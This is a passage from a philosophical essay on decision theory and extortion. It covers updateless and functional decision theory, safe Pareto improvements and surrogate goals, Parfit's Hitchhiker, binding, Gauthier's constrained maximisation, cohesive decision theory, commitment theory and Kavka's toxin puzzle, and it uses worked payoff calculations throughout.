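An updateless agent might also decide not to extort anyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has her reason as if she did not yet know whether she would be the extortionist or the target. With the ransomware payoffs, a paid demand moves $100 from one role to the other, so she gains nothing on average, while a refused demand destroys $10,050. She therefore does at least as well with a policy of never making threats, even after she learns that she could profit from one. The essay stresses that this requires a strong correlation between her decision and those of other potential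 extortionists. If they would threaten her anyway, she gains nothing from her restraint.

Safe Pareto improvements instead aim to make conflict less harmful without settling who should yield. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines them as changes to agents' bargaining strategies that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies were. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems. An early version of the idea is the surrogate goal. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year.

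In the ransomware game, the company could adopt a surrogate goal of protecting a worthless file. It would pay just as often and just as much to protect this file as to protect its real data. Suppose the attacker would lose $50 by destroying real data but only $40 by deleting the file, because the police would take less interest. He would then prefer to threaten the file. If the company pays, the result is the same as it would be without the surrogate goal. If the company refuses and the attacker carries out his threat, the company loses nothing instead of $10,000, and the attacker loses $40 instead of $50.

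The surrogate helps both sides only if the company keeps paying as often as before. Once the attacker has threatened a worthless file, the company loses nothing by refusing, so it is strongly tempted to refuse. If the attacker foresees this, he goes back to threatening the real data. If he instead raises his demands because conflict has become less harmful, the company may end up worse off. A surrogate goal therefore needs its own credible commitment, and probably has to be in place before either side makes other bargaining commitments.

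Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify afterwards. Across three settings, they find efficient methods for some versions of the problem, but in others even deciding whether an improvement exists is computationally hard. DiGiovanni argues that the approach doesn't shift bargaining power or require agreement about fairness. He also warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule it out. A safe Pareto improvement leaves open who gets the $100 advantage of leading, so the race continues, but losing control of it would cost much less.

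### Threats, offers and penalties

A refusal policy also has to distinguish extortion from ordinary trade, since someone who refused every demand for money could buy nothing. The usual account takes as its baseline how well off the target would have been without the demand. An extortionist threatens to make her worse off than that, while a trader offers to make her better off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses a definition of this kind and suggests that the baseline might be what the person making the demand would have done if he were simply maximising his own utility.

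The payoffs after the demand are not enough to distinguish extortion from an ordinary offer. When Alice demands $1,000, Bob can pay it or lose $10,000. He faces the same two outcomes when a plumber offers to fix a leak for $1,000 that would otherwise do $10,000 of damage. But the leak would have done that damage even if the plumber had never come, whereas Bob would have lost nothing without Alice.

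UDT and FDT can handle this contrast without defining extortion, because they compare policies. Refusing to pay is a bad policy against the plumber, because he stays at home if he foresees it and the leak costs Bob $10,000. It is a good policy against Alice if she responds to forecasts, because she then makes no threat when she foresees a refusal, and Bob loses nothing.

The baseline is less clear in other cases. Suppose a passer-by sees a child drowning and tells her father that he will save her for $1,000. He is making an offer if the baseline is what a selfish passer-by would do, which is walk on, but he is making a threat if the baseline is the rescue he owes her. Oddly, the selfish baseline would also let a man who trained himself to enjoy wrecking cars demand $1,000 to leave a car alone and call it an offer, because he would otherwise wreck it for fun. To deter him, the car's owner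 would need to know whether he acquired the taste in order to collect such payments, just as a target needs to know why an extortionist ignores forecasts.

Legal penalties are even harder for the baseline account to handle. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this is technically extortion of a pure egoist, who without the law would help nobody and face no penalty. The essay still treats the law as legitimate, because the average person is better off with such laws, whereas most people would be better off if extortion did not exist. It adds that the law can also be seen as a trade.

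Comparing policies also fails to distinguish the law from extortion. The state threatens everyone with the penalty, including people it expects to disobey, so an egoist who resolves never to comply cannot prevent the threat and is punished. If the penalty is worse than the trouble of helping, UDT recommends helping, for the same reason that it recommends paying when a company faces a gang that attacks everyone. The law is legitimate because of its effect on people in general, which the egoist's payoffs do not include. An agent can therefore use a refusal policy based on expected utility to decide which demands to resist, but not to judge which are unjust.

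### What pragmatic FDT does when threatened

The July 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT states that when others try to extort an agent through predictions, she ignores the match between her decision and the prediction and falls back on CDT. It also states that a CDT agent typically pays in the ransomware game. Together, these statements seem to imply that an agent following pragmatic FDT pays the ransom, but the proposal uses the same game to defend refusing.

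The proposal's own procedure gives a different answer. The company's CDT baseline is to pay, which costs $100. Let q be the probability the company assigns to the attacker's forecast really matching the company's decision. If it does, a policy of refusing costs nothing. Otherwise, refusing costs $10,000.

Value(refuse) = −(1 − q) × $10,000

Refusing beats the baseline if q is above 99%. If q is lower, or the gang attacks everyone, the company falls back on CDT and pays. So under this procedure, the company refuses an attacker who is very likely to have read its policy. This contradicts the remark about falling back if that remark covers ransomware.

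The two remarks are consistent if they concern different kinds of extortion. In the ransomware game, the attacker can still cause harm after making his demand, so a CDT agent has a reason to pay. In the other kind, a predictor asks a woman for $100 and tells her that he has already destroyed $10,000 of her savings if he predicted that she would refuse. If she falls back on CDT, she keeps the $100, because paying can't bring the savings back. She would feel pressure to pay only if she treated his past prediction as depending on her present choice. A predictor who destroys savings only when he expects the threat to work therefore has no reason to target her.

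The remark makes sense on that reading, but the proposal does not include that distinction, and its procedure does not guarantee the result. If the woman is sure that the forecast matches her decision and thinks there is more than a 1% chance that her savings are gone, a policy of paying does better than her baseline, so she pays. And if the predictor destroys the savings of everyone he expects to refuse, even those the threat could not influence, an agent who falls back on CDT keeps her $100 but loses the $10,000.

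## Commitment as an alternative to a new theory of rational choice

Many critics of FDT accept that a policy of refusing is worth having against an extortionist who responds to forecasts, but deny that it is rational to carry out the policy once the threat has arrived. Some philosophers try to keep both judgements, so that an agent can benefit from the policy while CDT remains the correct account of rational choice. Others, several of whom wrote long before FDT, hold that the earlier plan or disposition makes the later act rational.

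### Parfit's Hitchhiker

These views disagree about Parfit's Hitchhiker. A traveller carrying no money is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will withdraw $1,000 there and pay him. Once they arrive, he can't make her pay. She cares only about her life and her money, and she will never see him again.

Suppose also that the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time and that dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The expected costs of the two policies are

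Cost(pay) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Cost(keep the money) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Paying is the better policy whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. But once the traveller is in the city, she should keep the money according to CDT, EDT and Guaranteed Payoffs, because she is already safe and knows it. Under FDT she pays, since the driver would probably have left her behind if her decision procedure returned "keep the money".

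Some supporters of FDT deny that she gives up a guaranteed $1,000. They argue that if the driver predicted accurately, reaching the city and then not paying was never possible, so when she considers not paying, she should picture herself dying in the desert. Critics reply that she is plainly in the city, whatever she does next.

The traveller's loss is easier to accept than the one in Bomb. When she pays, the driver has already predicted correctly that she would and has saved her life in exchange. If the driver had wrongly predicted that she wouldn't pay, he would have left her in the desert.

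### Judging acts and dispositions separately

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes Global CDT, which applies CDT's standard to anything one can evaluate, including acts, dispositions, characters and sets of rules. The right option in each category is the one with the highest expected utility. In the desert, the right disposition for the traveller is to pay, because having it causes the driver to rescue her. Once she is in the city, the right act is to keep the money.

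MacAskill makes the same distinction in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is the right act, but it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, provided that other people can recognise such a person or that her past conduct affects her later opportunities. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" because no single thing is both rational and irrational; cooperating is an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition.

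The proposal depends on the premise that a good disposition does not make the acts it produces rational. Under the proposal, the assessment of the disposition also changes over time. In the city, the traveller would be $1,000 better off if she were disposed to keep the money, because the driver can no longer respond to her disposition.

### Binding

An agent can also fix the later act in advance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe binding, the ability to commit irrevocably to a future course of action, in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Their puzzles involve infinitely many choices and need no predictor. Meacham (2010) retells one of them in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses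 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces.

Accepting one more piece never changes whether the total is infinite, so Eve accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and keep her place in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues do not blame Eve's decision theory for her loss. They hold that an agent who makes only rational choices cannot be faulted, even if she would have done better had she been able to bind herself.

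In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that binding effectively turns the later self into an automaton. A traveller who binds herself in the desert to hand over the $1,000 in the city will carry out that plan without weighing her options or deciding to pay. Schwarz can therefore hold that nobody rationally decides to pay, while accepting that a rational agent might end up paying. His account relies on the premise that carrying out a binding plan is not a choice.

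Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Her success doesn't justify the advice a theory gives to someone without those options. A traveller who follows CDT and can't bind herself will probably die in the desert, and Meacham counts this kind of result against CDT. He points out that omniscience would be useful too, but that is no reason to ignore a theory's bad results for agents who lack it.

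People also have to bind themselves before the forecast, and they seldom know that a predictor is about to examine them. They could bind themselves to one-boxing in every Newcomb problem they might meet, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends. Schwarz doubts that this would benefit them. In his Newcomb's Revenge, as in the similar case from Bentham's Bulldog, the predictor rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, but people committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, while those who would two-box there get $1,001,000.

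If the predictors are perfect, a commitment to one-boxing gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and costs $1,000,000 in the Revenge case. The commitment is worth making only if the agent thinks Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely to arise than the Revenge case. A commenter replied that Newcomb's problem is far more likely, because people constantly offer trust to those they judge trustworthy and hardly ever reward them for being willing to betray it. That seems right about ordinary life. Schwarz answered that ordinary people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so CDT may already recommend cooperation to them.

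### Pride and revenge

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz treats blackmail as he treats the case of the woman and her clone, by changing what the agent cares about. A man with a strong sense of pride might rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than submit. For him, refusing has the best consequences, so CDT recommends it. A blackmailer who knows this leaves the man alone, just as he would an FDT agent.

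In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a CDT agent pays if she values keeping her word, or rewarding the driver, at more than $1,000. By her own standards, betraying the driver would be worse than paying, so paying isn't a loss. The proposal assumes that an agent can have such preferences and that they are strong enough to outweigh the temptation not to pay.

Preferences are less precise than policies. The proud man also refuses an extortionist who threatens everyone, even though refusing then does not prevent the threat. Pride also gives him no reason to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz accepts that his CDT agent would still take both boxes. He thinks this hardly matters, because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

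### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier defended the opposite view. His "constrained maximiser" is disposed to keep agreements with similarly disposed people, even when breaking one would benefit her. Gauthier argued that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably, so others exclude the untrustworthy from profitable agreements. Being trustworthy is therefore in a person's interests, and he concluded that acting on that disposition is rational. On this view, the traveller should pay because the disposition to pay is good for her. The argument depends on the premise, which MacAskill denies, that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is good to have.

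In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) attacks this premise with a case that resembles Bomb. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that the victim should ignore the threat and die, but later revised his view.

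Parfit considers three versions of it. They give the following results in the three cases if an agent whose disposition fails the test falls back on ordinary self-interest, and if the agent in Bomb became disposed to take Left before the forecast.

| An act is rational if it comes from a disposition that | Hitchhiker, in the city | Threat over the coconut | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) the agent acquired because she reasonably expected it to improve her life | Pay | Refuse and die | Left |
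| (B) she still has reason to think improved her life | Pay | Hand it over, unless the disposition once saved her life | Right |
| (C) she has reason to think is improving her life now | Keep the money | Hand it over | Right |

Version A is the closest to FDT, and Gauthier gave it up in response to the coconut case. Version B fits the intuition that the traveller owes the driver something while the agent in Bomb owes nobody anything. But Parfit points out that B could still require someone to die rather than give up a coconut, because ignoring threats had saved him years earlier. Version C avoids this, but it no longer supports keeping a promise that one could secretly break.

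Parfit's other example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber sees that threats are useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. Gauthier's view implies that burning the manuscripts is also rational, even if the robber needs no further proof of madness. Parfit finds this implication hard to believe.

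In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2022) states the more general premise behind Gauthier's view, that the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance rationality's aim if people followed it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar premise when they argue for FDT from the utility its agents obtain. The LessWrong essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* rejects this kind of argument, arguing that rewards for having a disposition need not make the resulting acts reasonable.

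Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's early argument that, according to the ordinary theory of self-interest, people should adopt Gauthier's theory instead. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, what it implies people should believe is irrelevant. The same objection applies to anyone who treats a CDT agent's wish to become an FDT agent as proof that FDT is correct.

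### Resolute choice, Fisher and Meacham

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice justifies the act by a plan instead of a disposition. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even when a later step, taken alone, has become harmful. If the traveller resolved in the desert to pay, she pays in the city. McClennen assumes that adopting a good plan gives an agent sufficient reason to complete it. The theory therefore applies less well to a traveller who fell unconscious before she could make any plan.

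Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's view in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He assesses dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the visit to the predictor. In the Hitchhiker, a critical point before the driver's judgement would make paying rational. One objection is that a predictor might have gathered all her evidence before the agent was born, when the agent had no dispositions to assess. Fisher accepts that appeals to intuition do not decide between his theory and CDT. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality, and his case depends on this being the right test.

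Meacham describes a rule that needs neither an earlier plan nor willpower. His cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, had she been able. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w is a possible world, ic(w : CS) is its probability by the agent's initial beliefs if she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is its value by her initial preferences. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. The traveller pays even if she was unconscious in the desert, since paying is the better strategy by her initial beliefs.

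Meacham's theory is very close to UDT, and both depend on the premise that the agent's initial probabilities are the right ones for evaluating a strategy. Meacham says it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent happened to have, and prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence. The theory can be causal or evidential, depending on how one calculates ic(w : CS).

The theory also has an awkward result for an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere in a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going even though she will probably drink. Meacham offers the theory mainly to show that agents can avoid disaster without binding themselves, and he allows that some standard theory may still be the best overall.

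### Commitment theory

Commitment theory, proposed in July 2026, is an attempt to reach FDT's recommendations without claiming that the losing act is rational. The argument has five steps.

1. If an agent could commit now to refusing a blackmailer who responds to forecasts, everyone agrees that she should.
2. Similar commitments would help her in many other problems.
3. Instead of making each one separately, she can make a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.
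4. It is good by definition to be committed to such acts, so she should make the general commitment as soon as possible.
5. From then on she acts as an FDT agent would, although she may regard some of her acts as irrational.

Under this commitment, the traveller pays while wishing she could keep the money, and the agent in Bomb* takes Left and dies. On this proposal, her motive is like loyalty to her past self. On this view, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies which situations the general commitment covers.

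Step 4 is less obvious than it looks, because a commitment's usefulness can depend on when the agent makes it. Suppose a predictor examines the agent and fills the boxes on Monday, and the agent makes the general commitment on Tuesday and chooses on Wednesday. FDT recommends one-boxing if Monday's forecast depended on her decision procedure. The wording of the commitment also seems to require one-boxing, since committing on Sunday would have led the predictor to fill box B.

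But on Tuesday, a CDT agent has no reason to include this case, because including it will cost her $1,000 and cannot affect the contents of the box. If she leaves it out, her commitment does not match FDT. To include it, she needs a reason other than the benefits of committing, but the argument for step 4 relied only on those benefits.

The proposal's reply is that people hardly ever face this problem, because nobody has studied them closely enough to tell, before they commit, whether they will adopt FDT or only commit to future cases. That may well be true, but it shows only that the two theories rarely differ in practice. With Newcomb's usual prizes, they would differ even if the forecast depended only very slightly on which of these commitments the person will make.

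Commitment theory handles unforeseen problems better than a list of particular promises, or dispositions and rules formed with familiar cases in mind. The agent does not need to have thought of deserts or bombs. When a new problem arises, she works out what she would have committed to and does it. Newcomb's Revenge still matters, since the general commitment is good in advance only if the unknown problems in which it helps outweigh those in which it hurts.

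Another claimed advantage of the proposal is that it does better than a simple form of FDT in counterfactual mugging on a coin whose result was already determined. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the predictor looks up the trillionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is 1, it pays her $10,000, provided she would have paid the $100. The digit could never have been different, so an agent who learns that it is 0 may conclude that she wins the $10,000 in no possible world. An agent who committed to paying while she still thought 0 and 1 equally likely pays anyway, and her commitment was worth $4,950 on average when she made it.

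If she already knew the digit when she made the general commitment, a promise to pay could only cost her $100. She would instead have to ask what she would have promised before she did the calculation, and the proposal doesn't specify how much mathematics she should imagine not knowing. UDT has the same problem with logical updatelessness. If commitment theory recommends paying where a simple form of FDT does not, their recommendations sometimes differ. Commitment theory matches FDT understood as a broad family of theories that includes UDT.

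### CDT agents that modify themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure illustrates the gap over earlier forecasts. Suppose a program that follows CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem many times and can rewrite itself on Tuesday. It evaluates each possible rewrite by its causal effects.

If a 99% accurate predictor will make its forecast by inspecting the new program, a rule of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and a rule of two-boxing $11,000, so the program installs one-boxing for such cases. If the forecast was made on Monday, the contents of the box are already fixed and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever they are, so the program installs two-boxing.

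The new agent, which LessWrong users sometimes call "Son-of-CDT", follows neither CDT nor FDT. Before it chooses, it checks whether its rewritten code influenced the forecast. If a predictor makes a forecast on Friday from a copy saved on Sunday, before the rewrite, the agent treats the forecast as if it had been made before the rewrite too, and takes both boxes. A good predictor who studies the old copy can foresee both the rewrite and this choice, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

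For the same reason, the system in retro blackmail had nothing to gain from binding itself after the researcher obtained its code. Meacham gives an extreme version in which the predictor predicts the agent's choice before the agent is born. A CDT agent who can bind herself at any moment of her life still takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

### Whether deciding is enough

A program can commit by editing its code, but under commitment theory a person must commit by an act of will. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests whether a person can do this. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would receive the money in the morning and be free to change her mind afterwards.

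Once she has the money, she has no reason to drink. Kavka argued that a rational person would foresee this and so could not form the intention at midnight. Gauthier disagreed. He held that if she sincerely forms the intention, the rational act the next day is the best one compatible with her commitment, so she drinks.

The billionaire pays for an intention to drink, whereas the driver in the desert rescues the traveller only after predicting that she will pay. A person who sincerely intended to drink but then did not would keep the million. If a traveller sincerely intended to pay but would not do so once in the city, a driver who judged only her intentions would rescue her, but a better predictor would leave her behind. She therefore needs a commitment that will still hold in the city.

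The July 2026 proposal argues that people can make such commitments, because someone who resolves to get up early often does so without feeling like it in the morning. This example is too weak to support the claim, because the early riser usually still has a reason to get up, such as a train to catch, while the toxin drinker and the traveller have no selfish reason left to follow through. The proposal accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life was at stake.

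A person's beliefs about rationality may also affect whether she can commit. Writing about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier claimed that people who thought retaliation irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. If so, commitment theory is difficult to put into practice, since it requires people to commit to acts they may still call irrational. Parfit replies that people can sometimes acquire a disposition to do what they think irrational, as the man with the drug does, though they may need drugs or hypnosis. He adds that even if it were useful to believe that such acts are rational, this would not make the belief true.

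People may also keep costly promises because they would be ashamed to break them. If the traveller's shame at cheating the driver would be worse than losing $1,000, then paying is in her interest and CDT recommends it. Her decision in the desert would then have worked by giving her something to lose, much as pride does for the blackmail victim.

### What still divides the two camps

Parfit says that the ordinary theory of self-interest and Gauthier's theory agree about which dispositions to acquire and disagree only about whether acting on them is rational. Superson (2005) takes a middle position, arguing that people should evaluate dispositions and acts in light of each other. If everyone had the same fixed disposition, this disagreement would not affect what anyone did.

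The views differ when the traveller's disposition to pay is not fixed. Suppose a pharmacy in the city sells a $10 pill that removes this disposition, and the driver can do nothing about it. On MacAskill's and Schwarz's views, she should take the pill if she can still choose, because it saves her $990. Under FDT and cohesive decision theory, she should not buy the pill and should pay the driver. A driver who knows about the pharmacy will rescue her only if he expects her not to buy the pill, so a commitment that helps her in the desert must also rule out buying it.
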